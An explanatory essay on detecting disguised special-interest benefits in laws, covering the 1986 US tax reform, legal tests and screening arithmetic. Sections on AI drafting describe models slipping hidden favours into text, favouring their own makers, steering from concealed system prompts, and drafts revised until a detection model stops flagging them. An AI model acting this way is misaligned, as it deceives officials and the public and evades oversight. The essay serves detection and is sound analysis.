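# Detecting hidden special-interest benefits in AI-drafted laws and rules

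## What a disguised special benefit is

A disguised special benefit is an advantage that a law or rule gives to one party, or a few identifiable parties, without naming them. Journalists, rival legislators, official staff and courts have long looked for such provisions, mostly by comparing the wording with facts about particular companies and places. Officials now also use language models (AI systems that produce text) to write and edit drafts, and these provisions can get into laws that way too.

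For example, a clause in the tax bill that the US Senate Finance Committee wrote in 1986 gave a tax break on certain corporate debts. It described a borrower that had incorporated in Delaware on March 18, 1983, taken on the debt before May 30, 1985, and then passed it to an affiliate that dated from October 17, 1890 and did business mainly in California. The clause ran to 131 words, and only the oil company Unocal fit the description. According to Church, in *A Flock of Fine-Tuned Favors*, Unocal had taken on $4.4 billion of debt to fight off a takeover and stood to save $50 million in tax. Church called the wording a "triumph of devious verbosity". Nothing in the clause was false, but a reader would have needed the right company records to work out who gained. The Senate struck it out that June.

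### General words, special effects

A disguised special benefit is worded like a general law but has the effect of a special one. American state constitutions often forbid "special" laws, so lawyers there have had to define them. Dyson (2016), in *Special Legislation and Local Approval*, a guide for the Minnesota legislature, explains how courts distinguish the two. A general law operates uniformly, even if it divides people into classes and treats the classes differently, while a special law applies only to particular members of a class. For example, a tax rate for all breweries is general, and a rate for one brewery is special. Woodfin, in *Preserving the Virginia Constitution's Prohibition on Special Legislation*, points out that the difference is largely one of degree. Laws range from those that apply uniformly throughout the state, which few statutes do, to those whose text singles out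 a particular person or group.

A provision's beneficiary class is everyone who meets its conditions, now or later. The class is closed if nobody else can ever join. The usual way to close a class is to tie it to historical facts, according to Better Balance's *STATE SUBSTANTIVE AND PROCEDURAL CONSTRAINTS* (2017). Unocal's class was closed because no company can choose to incorporate on a date that has already passed. Minnesota House Research's *Special Legislation* explains that courts are more likely to uphold an open class, which others can enter by meeting the criteria.

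In tax law, a transition rule lets some taxpayers keep the old treatment after the law changes, for instance because they are halfway through building a factory that they planned under the old law. *Rifle shot* (Martin 1998) defines a rifle shot as a transition rule "to help a single taxpayer or a small group of taxpayers". The name also suits other tax provisions aimed at so few taxpayers. In budget law, an earmark is spending that a legislator asks to have directed to a particular recipient or place. The House of Representatives' definition excludes money awarded by formula or competition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Earmark Disclosure Rules in the House* (2026). Many earmarks name their recipient openly, so they are not disguised.

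The tax counterpart, officially called a limited tax benefit in the US, is a tax preference with very few beneficiaries (at most ten under the main House test). The Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law's *Limited Tax Benefit* classifies it as a tax expenditure, meaning revenue the government gives up through a tax break, and notes that House disclosure rules treat it as a form of earmark.

### Four ways to aim without a name

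Drafters can identify a beneficiary by describing past facts, as they did for Unocal. The same 1986 tax reform ended a tax credit for investment in equipment but kept it for any firm that had agreed before September 26, 1985 to lease a building as its "world headquarters". Congress based those conditions on the investment bank Merrill Lynch's situation.

A numerical threshold or formula can also single out one person or place, without referring to past events. In 2010 Arizona required two extra board members, elected at large, for community colleges in counties of at least three million people, and only Maricopa County was that big. The class is open because another county could grow to that size. The state's supreme court upheld the law in *Gallardo v. Arizona* (2014) without requiring that such growth be likely within any particular time.

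With a definition and an exception, the main rule stays general and the aiming happens in the carve-out. New Orleans banned food pushcarts from its French Quarter in 1972, except for vendors who had worked there for eight years or more before that January. Two vendors qualified, one with hot dogs and one with ice cream. (The exception also turns on a past fact. Real provisions mix the methods freely.)

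A law can disguise a special benefit by leaving a key choice to an official after it passes. A US budget law of July 2025 ordered the transfer of a "space vehicle" to a NASA centre and then to a nearby place of display, with $85 million for the move and a new building. The vehicle had only to have flown in space and carried astronauts, and NASA's administrator would choose it with the agreement of an entity that NASA would designate. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of a Space Vehicle* (2025) found that about 30 craft appeared to meet these criteria: three shuttle orbiters, 15 Apollo command modules, 10 Gemini capsules and two X-15 aircraft. Press reports nevertheless took the clause to allow the shuttle Discovery to be moved from the Smithsonian's museum in Virginia to Houston. The Space Review attributes the vague wording to the special budget procedure used for the law, which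 barred overly specific earmarks.

### Ten firms and one clause

An invented case shows how the four methods combine. Suppose that a government brings in a levy on industrial water use in 2026, and that the bill contains this exemption:

> No levy applies to a food plant that, on 31 December 2025, (a) held a water licence dated before 1 July 1962, (b) employed at least 400 people and (c) carried on, in the Minister's opinion, substantial research with a university. "Food plant" means a plant that on that date processed food other than meat, poultry or fish.

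Ten firms process food in the country, each with one plant.

| Firm | Product | Licence dated | Employees | University research | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambry Mills | Flour | 1948 | 210 | None | Employees |
| Brockley Dairy | Cheese | 1971 | 650 | Large programme | Licence date |
| Corrow Canning | Vegetables | 1955 | 480 | One small project | Minister's opinion |
| Dunmere Meats | Beef | 1939 | 900 | Large programme | Definition |
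| Eskhall Sugar | Sugar | 1958 | 520 | Large programme | Nothing |
| Farrant Fish | Fish | 1961 | 430 | None | Definition |
| Gorsley Bakery | Bread | 1984 | 1,100 | None | Licence date |
| Hathering Juice | Juice | 2003 | 160 | One small project | Licence date |
| Inverlaw Poultry | Chicken | 1966 | 700 | None | Definition |
| Jedmoor Preserves | Jam | 1960 | 90 | None | Employees |

The definition looks routine, but it excludes Dunmere, Farrant and Inverlaw, which leaves seven firms. The licence date excludes Brockley, Gorsley and Hathering, and Ambry and Jedmoor are too small to qualify. That leaves Corrow and Eskhall. If the Minister decides that one small project is not "substantial", Eskhall Sugar will be the only firm that pays no levy.

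No single condition would have revealed the favour. The definition alone fits seven of the ten firms, the staff threshold seven, the licence date six, and the research condition, read strictly, three. A reviewer who checked separately whether each condition was reasonably broad would have passed them all. The favour comes from the combination, which only someone with the table can see. No firm can join the class later, because every condition depends on facts as they stood on a day before the bill existed.

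Licence registers and payrolls show whether a firm meets the other conditions, but condition (c) depends on the Minister's opinion, which no data set contains. A check made in advance can establish only that the choice will be between two firms.

### Why one beneficiary proves nothing

The table does not support the conclusion that Eskhall's owners bought the clause. Firms with old licences may have paid for their own reservoirs on a promise of free water, and perhaps only the larger ones still maintain them. Laws often have to cover unusual situations, and some of those situations apply to only one firm.

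The pushcart ban went to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1976, after a vendor with only two years in the French Quarter sued. A lower court had viewed the exception as a protected monopoly for the favoured sellers, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban with its exception. It held that the city could reasonably think newer businesses had less invested in the Quarter, and that two vendors with more than twenty years there had become part of the charm the ban was meant to protect. The case shows that a class of two can have a public justification. The ruling is weak evidence that the council acted for that reason, because the Court asked only whether the distinction was rationally related to a legitimate aim.

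Transition rules have a similar defence. The finance committee's chairman, Bob Packwood, argued that businesses which had planned long projects under the old law would be "unfairly disadvantaged" if they lost their tax benefits halfway. In Church's example, makers of communications satellites missed a deadline because US space disasters had kept their satellites on the ground, which was hardly their fault. The Los Angeles Times' *Metzenbaum Seeks to Curb ‘Transition Rules’* (1986) reported that most of the 175 custom-made transition rules in the Senate bill counted as a legitimate part of writing any tax bill. The same article quotes a committee aide who described the rules as rewards for senators "who are with us when we need them". Both accounts can be true of the same rule. Doran argues in *Legislative Compromise and Tax Transition Policy* that the freedom to grant or refuse such relief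 case by case helps legislators reach compromises.

Who narrowly misses out on a benefit is a better sign of a disguised special benefit than how many receive it. The Arizona Attorney General found that a law forgiving old property taxes was an invalid special law because it helped a handful of landowners and left out others in identical circumstances. In the invented case, Corrow has an older licence than Eskhall and nearly as many workers, but it pays the levy because of a research condition with no obvious connection to water. There may be a good reason for that condition, but somebody should have to explain it.

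### Who benefits, who meant it, who wrote it

So a detector has to find out three things about a suspect provision, and each needs different evidence. The first is who benefits, which a beneficiary count can show by applying the provision's conditions to real data, as with the ten firms. The second is whether anyone intended that result, and the evidence for this is in statements, letters and earlier drafts. The third is who put the words there, which requires source tracing, or following the text back to whoever proposed or wrote it.

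The companies that qualify under a rule can differ from the one it was written for, as happened with the "world headquarters" rule. Airborne Freight, which had no part in the rule's origin, had agreed in 1983 to lease a headquarters building, and it claimed the credit. The government replied that the exception was for Merrill Lynch and proposed narrower readings, for example that the firm must have leased the entire building. In *Airborne Freight Corporation v. United States* (1998), the Ninth Circuit declined to add those restrictions to the statute and held that Airborne qualified, though only for longer-lived equipment. In *United States v. Kjellstrom*, by contrast, a trial court had already held that Congress meant the rule for Merrill Lynch or, at most, for firms in a similar position. projectfinance.law's *Another Company Claimed Investment Credits* recounts that Scott Paper made a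 claim too. Counting beneficiaries would have turned up Airborne without showing which company Congress wrote the rule for.

With the space vehicle the count is even less use, since some thirty craft fit. Here the sponsor settled the other two questions in public. Senator Cornyn's office's *Cornyn Secures Relocation of Retired NASA Shuttle to Houston* (2025) credits the provision to the Texas senator John Cornyn and states that it is "aimed at the movement of Space Shuttle Discovery". (Knowing this did not end the matter: Benk, Folkenflik and Fenston (2026), in *A Virginia group wants to stop NASA's Space Shuttle Discovery from moving*, interviewed an activist who was still fighting the move in June 2026.)

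House rules are meant to reveal who would benefit from a provision before members vote on it. A member who requests a limited tax benefit must identify whoever is "reasonably anticipated to benefit", but only as far as the member knows. A member who passes on a lobbyist's text without asking what it does therefore has little to disclose.

### Three routes into an AI draft

An AI system can be in the same position as that member, between the person who wants the favour and the text that grants it. A disguised benefit can get into its draft in three ways.

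A disguised special benefit may be an instructed benefit, which a person told the system to write. In *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024), for example, researchers had a model play a corporate lobbyist and propose amendments that favoured a company without naming it. The intent and authorship of an instructed benefit can be traced to a person, provided that somebody kept the instructions.

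An inherited benefit comes from text or sources the system received. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide to policymaking with such models, lists collecting existing policies and writing first drafts among their uses. Suppose the ministry replaces its water levy some years later and gives a model the old act to work from. The model carries over the food-plant exemption as a standard clause. The official who asked for the draft has never heard of Eskhall Sugar, but whoever wrote the original may have known the firm well.

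A model-originated benefit comes from the system's own leanings, or from instructions that its user cannot see. For example, an official might ask a model which companies a new AI rule should cover, and the model might suggest a threshold that narrowly excludes its own maker. This example is hypothetical, and the evidence that models introduce such benefits is indirect. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker's controversies more favorably than those of other companies. The study found no such tendency in models from Alibaba, Meta and Google.

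Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, found something similar with opinions. They put 220 contested questions to six models, and all six could argue either side on request. When a user who leaned one way wanted help thinking a question through, the models' own positions affected their replies, to very different degrees. Of the replies that argued against the user's view, 85% didn't mention that the model had its own view. On public policy, though, three of the six mostly followed the user and two generally reached no verdict, so this influence is far from universal. Neither experiment involved drafting rules. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) comes closer, since it measured biases that models introduce when they edit text by people.

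Hidden instructions further complicate the question of intent. Finke and Casper cite a statement by xAI's head of engineering about the system prompt of its model Grok, the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything. Someone had changed the prompt to steer Grok away from sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. If a similar change shaped a clause in a bill, a person would have intended the result, but the official who requested the draft would have no record of the change.

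## Why benefits are disguised and how far wording can reveal them

The Unocal clause was worth $50 million to one company and cost the roughly 240 million people then living in the United States an average of about 21 cents. Unocal had good reason to pay lobbyists for months to win it, while no taxpayer had much reason to spend even a minute reading its 131 words.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why this imbalance persists. When a large group resists a bad law, every member gains, including those who did nothing, so most members leave the work to others. A few companies with millions at stake organise far more easily. But Acemoglu and Robinson point out in *Inefficient Redistribution* (2001) that large groups often gain from their size once they organise, so small groups are not stronger in general. For example, the National Rifle Association became a national force as its membership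 rose from one million in 1977 to 2.6 million in 1983.

Voters also pay less attention to a bill than interest groups do. They may know its title and main purpose, but interest groups pay people to read the rest. *Frankenstein's bills* (Kellogg 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, measured how far the sections of French, American and EU laws strayed from the subject in the law's title. Sections strayed more when lobbying was heavier, except on issues that the public cared a lot about. This fits the idea that hiding a favour works only where few people look, but a correlation can't show that lobbyists wrote the stray sections. The measure would probably miss Unocal's clause, because a tax break in a tax bill is on topic. Kellogg acknowledges that it suits unrelated additions better than exemptions that weaken a bill from within.

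### Why not simply pay them?

Economists at Chicago used to remark that the government could make farmers better off, and save taxpayers money, by giving them cash instead of running farm programmes. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, gives two reasons why governments don't just give special interests cash. First, people don't know how to move money efficiently from unorganised voters to organised groups, because hardly anyone studies something that is "obviously a bad thing to do". Second, voters accept such programmes only with "a certain element of concealment and confusion", and open cash payments are "just too blatant". People who promote these transfers therefore become good at inventing complicated procedures that hide them, and complicated procedures tend to waste money.

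Coate and Morris (1995) modeled the second reason in *On the Form of Transfers to Special Interests*. In their model, voters are fully rational and can see everything the politician does, but they are unsure whether a given project is needed and whether the politician is good or bad. A good politician wants what is best for society, while a bad one wants to enrich a special interest, either by paying it directly or by funding a project that it profits from. A direct payment reveals that the politician is bad, but a project may not, because a good politician might have funded it too.

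Suppose that 30 in 100 politicians are bad, and that a proposed bridge is needed in 80% of cases. Bad politicians always build it, to please a construction firm, and good ones build it only when it is needed. Then 30 bad politicians and 56 good ones build bridges, so a voter who sees a new bridge should put the chance that its sponsor is bad at 30 in 86, or 35%, only slightly above the original 30%. If the voter saw the politician give the firm a cheque instead, that chance would be 100%, because only a bad politician would pay the firm directly.

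Acemoglu and Robinson raise two problems with this disguise. First, it depends on the project being plausible. If the bridge were needed in only 10% of cases, just seven good politicians would build it, and the chance that a given builder was bad would be 81%. Second, an honest politician who subsidised farm prices for the good of the whole economy could later tax away the farmers' gains, proving that the subsidy was not a favour. The disguise works only if neither the party in power nor a rival can tax those gains away.

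### Would competition weed out the waste?

The main objection, which Coate and Morris call the Chicago view, is that political competition pushes politicians towards efficient transfers, so elaborate and wasteful disguises shouldn't last. *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) describes how this could happen. Taxes and subsidies have a deadweight cost, which is what society loses beyond the money that changes hands. As that cost rises, taxpayers resist more and the subsidised group pushes less for its subsidy.

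Suppose the unneeded bridge costs $10 million and earns the construction firm $1 million. A rival candidate could offer the firm $2 million in cash and still save taxpayers $8 million. The firm and taxpayers would both be better off, so the rival ought to win. Coate and Morris answer that voters don't know enough for this to work. Voters aren't sure the bridge is unneeded, and any candidate who openly offered the cash would reveal what sort of politician they were.

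Other economists explain wasteful transfers without assuming deception. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that farm subsidies keep people in farming, and that farmers want this because a larger group keeps its political power. Drazen and Limão show that even fully informed voters may choose a candidate who favours an inefficient policy. Caplan and Stringham (2005), in *Mises, Bastiat, Public Opinion, and Public Choice*, defend the view that mistaken beliefs about economics lead voters to ask for bad policies, such as tariffs, which they often get.

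These explanations work well for farm subsidies and tariffs, which openly help whole industries, but much less well for a 131-word description of Unocal. A benefit limited to a closed class can't attract new members, so it doesn't increase the group's size. And if voters had wanted to help Unocal, the drafters could have used its name. Becker's objection is also weaker here, because a tax break for one firm is nearly as efficient as cash. Disguising it doesn't require a project such as a bridge, only a change of wording, which takes little effort.

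Concealment is the most convincing explanation for benefits of this kind, but the drafter may not be hiding them from voters. Where a state constitution forbids special laws, the drafter may describe the beneficiary in general terms to satisfy a court. The sponsor of the "space vehicle" clause was open about its aim, and the clause was probably worded to satisfy budget rules.

### A machine search for small changes

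AI could make it easier to word a bill so that it favors a narrow interest. In *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, Sanders and Schneier (2023) argue that machine learning could search for the smallest change to a bill that would do the most for such an interest. They call these changes "microlegislation", a term from the political scientist Amy McKay, who studied how lobbyists' comments turned into amendments to the 2009 health-care bill.

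Their search has three parts:

1. A *policy proposal* system writes many small changes to the text and predicts whether a human reader would notice that each one matters.
2. An *impact assessment* estimates what each change would be worth to particular companies.
3. A *lobbying strategist* works out whom to persuade, and how, to get the best change passed.

In the full version, the first system would write millions or even billions of amendments, the second would pick the few most profitable to the client, and the third would plan how to pass them. Sanders and Schneier thought existing tools could attempt all three tasks. They considered picking amendments harder than writing them, mainly because someone has to turn legal wording into terms an economic model can use. They called full-scale use of the planning system "theoretical, but plausible".

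Current systems can do the first task. The model that acted as a corporate lobbyist in the 2024 experiment could already write such amendments, and models have improved a great deal since. A drafter can also use a second model to look for hidden benefits in the clause, and revise the wording until that model no longer flags any.

AI models can do much of the second task too. A 2026 model can read a clause, turn its conditions into a database query, run the query on company records and list the firms that qualify. Estimating how much each firm would gain is harder, because it often depends on private accounts. A lobbyist has the client's accounts and needs only a rough idea of everyone else's, while an outside reviewer starts without any of the accounts and doesn't know who the client is.

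It is less clear that AI can do the third task. A model can write a sensible-looking plan for winning a committee's votes, but whether the plan works depends on private promises and grudges that no data set contains. Sanders and Schneier expected lobbyists, rather than AI, to supply campaign money and access to legislators.

The same abilities are useful for defence. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, note that many companies already sell AI tools for analysing legislation, and that such tools could find loopholes or create them. Checking whether a machine wrote the text is less promising, because lobbyists would rework the system's output, and the 2023 essay predicts that nobody could recognise the mixture from the text alone.

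Some favours have no telltale wording. *How AI Could Write Our Laws* describes a 2013 Massachusetts bill that restricted the commercial use of data collected from schoolchildren online. Privacy advocates liked the bill, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. Because Microsoft would gain from a competitor's exclusion, the bill needed no clause that only Microsoft could satisfy, and a reviewer looking for suspiciously narrow conditions would have found none.

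### How much detail picks out one firm

When a favour does depend on narrow conditions, a drafter needs only a few. Suppose a country has 6 million firms, all incorporated in the past 30 years (about 10,958 days), and a clause covers only those that were incorporated on one exact date, are in a state with one in five of the country's firms, and belong to an industry with one in 200.

| Condition | Share of firms that meet it | Firms left |
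|---|---|---|
| None | All | 6,000,000 |
| Exact date of incorporation | 1 in 10,958 | 548 |
| State | 1 in 5 | 110 |
| Industry | 1 in 200 | 0.55 |

If the conditions were picked at random, the expected number of matching firms would be about 0.55. A drafter instead starts from a client and describes it, so at least one firm always fits, and 0.55 is roughly the expected number of other firms that fit by accident. On these assumptions, the chance that no other firm fits is about 58%. Adding a condition that only a tenth of firms meet would raise that chance to about 95%.

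Multiplying the shares like this is correct only if the conditions are independent, meaning that a firm that meets one is no more or less likely to meet the others. For real firms they aren't independent, partly because industries cluster geographically. If half of the firms in the chosen industry are in the chosen state, the expected number of accidental matches rises from 0.55 to about 1.4. A parent company may also set up five subsidiaries on the same day, in the same state and in the same line of business, so a description of one fits all five.

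Incorporation dates aren't spread evenly either. If firms can incorporate only on working days, about 250 a year, each date covers an average of 800 firms instead of 548, and the final figure rises to 0.8. Most existing firms are also fairly young, so an old date identifies a firm better than a recent one. A reviewer can use this kind of arithmetic to see that a clause is probably very narrow, but must check the actual records to find out whether one firm qualifies or six.

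An exact date in a clause looks odd, and a careful reader will wonder why it is there. A threshold can single out one firm without looking odd. Suppose the largest employer in an industry has 40,000 workers and the next largest has 22,000. A rule for firms in that industry "with more than 25,000 employees" then applies only to the largest, yet many innocent laws contain a similar round number.

A size threshold can single out one firm because firm sizes are so uneven. Most firms are small, a few are enormous, and the gaps between the largest can be wide enough to contain a round number. The threshold only has to fall between the largest and the second largest, as Arizona's population threshold for college boards did, so it doesn't have to describe the firm in any detail.

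A size criterion is much harder to disguise when it favours a mid-sized firm than when it favours the largest, because singling out a mid-sized firm takes more specific wording. To isolate a company with 4,050 workers, a drafter might have to write "between 4,040 and 4,060 employees", which looks as odd as specifying an incorporation date. So a reviewer who has only the text will tend to catch favours for mid-sized firms and miss favours for the biggest ones.

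### Six false alarms for every hit

Suppose a legislature nevertheless uses a screening system, human or machine, to flag suspicious provisions. A bill has 1,000 provisions, of which 10 secretly target a particular beneficiary. The system catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones. (These rates are assumptions, not measurements of any AI system.)

Suppose a system screens 1,000 provisions, ten of which are targeted to benefit a special interest. It catches eight of the ten and also flags 5% of the other 990, which is 49.5 on average. Only about one in seven of its 57.5 flags is right. Most are wrong despite the low error rate because there are 99 untargeted provisions for every targeted one.

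If checking one flag takes three hours, the whole list takes about 170 hours, or more than four working weeks, and nearly 150 of those hours are spent on innocent provisions. The screen may still be worthwhile, because checking all 1,000 provisions equally carefully would take 3,000 hours. It saves 94% of that work but misses two of the ten hidden benefits. Publishing the list unchecked would be a bad idea because it would accuse about six innocent sponsors for each guilty one.

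Cutting false alarms helps more than catching the last few favours. If the system caught all ten but still flagged 5% of innocent provisions, only one flag in six would be correct. If it still caught eight but flagged just 1% of innocent provisions, nearly half of its flags would be correct. Choosing where to look also helps. If 100 provisions in a batch of 1,000 were targeted, 64% of the original system's flags would be correct. Such a high share of targeted provisions is more plausible in last-minute exceptions to a tax bill than in a whole budget.

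A second screen with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. It would cut the 57.5 flagged provisions to about nine, 72% of them genuine, though the two screens together would miss 3.6 of the original ten. But two language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes. If both tend to flag exact dates and pass round numbers, the second will mostly repeat the first one's results. A check against company records is more likely to make different mistakes.

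AI drafting could make these numbers worse. If it led to ten times as many provisions, with the same mixture of good and bad, the screen would produce 575 flags and about 1,725 hours of checking, roughly a year's work for one person. A lobbyist with access to the same or a similar screening system could also test each clause in advance and submit only those that pass. Innocent drafters would have no reason to test theirs, so they would set off as many false alarms as before. If the system then caught only two of the ten targeted provisions, one flag in 26 would be correct.

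## How the hidden provisions of the 1986 tax reform were found

The Senate's bill for the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which rewrote the US federal income tax, ran to 1,489 pages. People found favours in it without screening software, by reading closely and looking companies up in public records. Their search is the best-documented of its kind, and the record also shows some of what they missed.

### A thousand requests

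The Act lowered tax rates and ended many deductions and credits. Congress and President Reagan wanted total tax receipts to stay the same, so other taxpayers had to make up whatever a company saved under a transition rule. In *Apache Bend Apartments, Ltd. v. United States*, an appeals court opinion on the rules, Goldberg (1992) called a general rule for everyone who had invested under the old law "eminently fairer" but far more costly. Individual rules let members of Congress satisfy the constituents who had asked for help without endangering the bill.

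A company that wanted a rule needed a member of Congress to request it from Bob Packwood's Finance Committee in the Senate or Dan Rostenkowski's Ways and Means Committee in the House. The Los Angeles Times reported that every member of Packwood's committee got at least a few rules and that early backers of the bill got more. Some senators outside the committee received one or two for helping to protect the bill from amendments. Rostenkowski had won over his committee partly by agreeing to hundreds of rules worth almost $26 billion.

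Packwood told the Senate that there had been more than 1,000 requests. Hearing ten witnesses on each, for ten minutes apiece, would have taken more than 200 eight-hour days. He therefore gave his staff selection rules and asked them to judge the merits. They recommended several hundred requests. He admitted that he would have given a request from Bob Dole, the Senate majority leader, "reasonably high priority". David Durenberger of Minnesota told colleagues that he had used his committee seat "to get special rules for my people".

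Senator Carl Levin accepted the usual defence of the rules, that these taxpayers had relied on the old law, but asked about businesses that couldn't afford a lobbyist. He had also wanted a list of the rules so that he could work out their standards and see whether anyone in his state met them.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How the influential win billions in special tax breaks*, the reporters Donald Barlett and James Steele pointed out that Congress had rewritten the tax code in 1981, 1982, 1984 and 1986, so a fair system would have needed transition rules for millions of taxpayers or for none. Farmers who had bought tractors lost the investment tax credit without exception, while a large trucking company, whose main owner was a major Republican donor, kept it. Reliance on the old law can't explain why Congress helped that company and not the farmers, though any particular company may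 really have relied on it.

### Why Unocal lost its clause

Howard Metzenbaum, an Ohio Democrat, attacked the rules on the Senate floor in June 1986. He threatened to force recorded votes on as many as 19 of what he called "greed rules", including a $1.2 billion provision for foreign investors in American property and an exemption for owners of racehorses. He began with Unocal's clause, and the Senate deleted it by 60 to 33.

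Exposure alone doesn't explain that result, because Packwood had defeated earlier attacks on the same clause. Its sponsor, Pete Wilson of California, had since defied the Senate leadership by supporting amendments to restore tax breaks for retirement savings and charitable gifts. Packwood then freed his allies to vote against Wilson's clause. Church also reported that Packwood wanted to retaliate.

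The deletion saved less than 1% of the $5.5 billion that the committee's transition rules would cost. About 170 other special provisions stayed in the bill, by Church's count. Senators were more eager to add favours than to remove them, and Ted Stevens of Alaska complained that Finance Committee members were keeping the privilege to themselves.

The Senate also passed a nonbinding resolution asking the conference committee, which would merge the House and Senate bills, to report the reason for each transition rule, who would profit from it and by how much. Voteview's *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 529* records that the Senate then passed the bill by 97 to 3.

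The Senate later put two lists in the Congressional Record, one in June and one in September, but they matched names to page numbers instead of to clauses, so readers still had to work out which rule was meant for whom. The trial judge in *United States v. Kjellstrom*, the later dispute over the "world headquarters" rule, used both lists. The September list had four names for one page of the final bill: Merrill Lynch, an offshore drilling firm, a pipeline and a sewage project. That page contained only two rules, one on headquarters and one on gas pipelines, so the judge assigned the headquarters rule to Merrill Lynch by elimination.

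The second list came very late. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, congressional leaders withheld even a partial list from House members until after they voted on September 25. The New York Times printed the Senate's list on September 26. The Congressional Record (1986) for that day shows Dole hoping for an immediate vote, although some senators were still waiting for answers from the Joint Committee on Taxation and others wanted to discuss the transition rules. The Senate approved the final bill 74 to 23 on September 27, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 677*.

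Shortly before that vote, Metzenbaum asked about a clause that would save some dairy farmers, mostly in California and Nebraska, $22 million. He wanted to know whether they were small farmers or large corporations, and whether they were American. Packwood, who was in charge of the bill and had approved the clause, replied, "I have no idea who the individual or corporate beneficiaries are." Either he was evading the question or he had been able to approve the clause without knowing who would benefit.

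### From a clause to a company

Barlett and Steele investigated for 15 months, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* (1989). They began publishing the results on April 10, 1988, in *The Great Tax Giveaway* (Barlett and Steele, 1988), which paired clauses from the Act with the taxpayers they had identified.

| Facts in the clause | Beneficiary | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware company formed on March 31, 1983, with a marine business in the Virgin Islands | Bizcap | $5.9 million, including a penalty |
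| Port terminal and oil pipeline from the Los Angeles area to Midland, Texas | Pacific & Texas Pipeline | About $500 million |
| Partnership with a tax year starting May 1, 1986, and capital gains by May 29 | Bear Stearns | $8 million |
| Two new car-carrying ships costing about $47 million | Central Gulf Lines | $8 million |
| Energy projects that a federal regulator had certified before March 2, 1986 | Hundreds of companies and investors | $26 million for one Pennsylvania plant |

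Bizcap, a Dallas company with its headquarters in the US Virgin Islands, had used a disputed loophole to avoid tax on its income from the mainland. The 1986 Act closed the loophole, including for past years that were still open to challenge. But one clause exempted any company that ran a marine business in the islands in the fiscal year ending May 31, 1986, and had incorporated in Delaware on the date in the table.

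Only companies with that loophole had any use for the exemption, so a reader could begin looking for the beneficiary among them. There were dozens of these companies, whereas a reader with only an incorporation date would have to search millions of firms. If there were 60, all formed on working days over five years, the chance that at least one other shared Bizcap's date would be about 5%, even before the reader checked for a marine business. Some of these companies were also in dispute with the tax authorities, and such disputes leave court files.

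The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A tax favor for backer of conservative causes* shows how much those files contained. The tax authorities had claimed $5.1 million from Bizcap for 1983 and 1984, plus a penalty of about $768,000. William Bowen, the Dallas investor who controlled the company, described businesses in the islands with 66 employees and $4 million in sales in an affidavit filed in federal court on St. Thomas. They included a marina company and a marine supplier, which fits the clause. Court records also showed about $16.5 million in taxable income from outside the islands over the two years. Bizcap's reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, showed that it had paid $157 in income tax.

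Bizcap's own lawyers provided the best confirmation. They told the court that applying the new law to past years would cause "endless litigation", but that the special provision would "fortunately" spare their client. Bizcap had to invoke the provision to benefit from it, which identified the company to anyone who read the case.

The reporters found out who benefited from the clause but not who had asked for it. Federal election records showed that Bowen gave $5,000 to Dole's political committee on July 31, 1986, while Dole and other negotiators were bargaining over the final bill. Bowen asked that the money go to candidates in Texas. The timing is suggestive, but Bowen was a regular Republican donor, and nobody involved would say how the clause had got into the bill.

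The pipeline was easier to identify because the clause gave its route. That route, from a port near Los Angeles to Midland, matched the Pacific & Texas company's plan for a 1,032-mile line costing $1.7 billion. Court records also provided evidence about influence. In 1987 the SEC sued the company and its founder, Cecil Owens, over the sale of unregistered shares. It alleged that the company had spent nearly half a million dollars on Owens' behalf, for purposes that included lobbying and political contributions. Owens and the company accepted an injunction without admitting or denying the allegations.

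### The official list had gaps too

The Senate Finance Committee and the Joint Committee on Taxation counted about 650 transition rules in the Act and estimated their cost at $10.6 billion, an average of about $16 million each. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that the official tally left out some beneficiaries, including Bizcap, and misidentified others. It estimated that thousands of individuals would profit, most of whom it could identify only as people with high incomes. It projected that the rules would cost two to three times the official estimate.

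These findings don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many such provisions there were. Barlett and Steele thought a methodical reader of the tax code's three million words could find some of them, but wrote that "it is impossible to detect them all". Many had wording that disguised their purpose, and others were in bills unrelated to income tax.

The five clauses in the table also show what sort of favour this kind of search finds most easily. All of them contain dates, and most describe something unusual enough to look up, such as a pair of ships. A favour that depended on a round number of employees would have given the reporters less to go on. (Transition rules tend to contain dates anyway, so five examples can't show how many favours of other kinds they missed.)

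Mistakes in the text could also frustrate a search. One clause gave special treatment to bonds from a state "admitted to the Union on June 14, 1776", three weeks before Congress approved the Declaration of Independence. No state fits that description, so a reader who took the clause literally would have found no beneficiaries, although the drafters clearly had a state in mind. Elsewhere the Act had "1935" instead of "1985".

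### The $300 million break that cost $7 billion

The official estimate was much further off for another tax break, which Congress's tax staff first expected to cost $300 million and later put at $7 billion. The $6.7 billion increase was nearly two-thirds of the official total for all 650 transition rules, while adding Bizcap to the list would have changed that total by less than 0.1%.

The Philadelphia Inquirer didn't name the break, but it was almost certainly an estate tax deduction for sales of shares to employee stock ownership plans, which hold a company's shares for its workers. Quimbee's *United States v. Carlton*, a summary of a later case, gives the same $300 million estimate. The dates also match, since Congress rewrote both the break and the deduction in December 1987.

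According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the original text of the 1986 act let an estate deduct half the proceeds of "any sale of employer securities" by its executor to an employee stock ownership plan. It didn't require the dead person to have owned the shares, so an executor could buy them on the market, sell them straight to the company's plan and claim the deduction.

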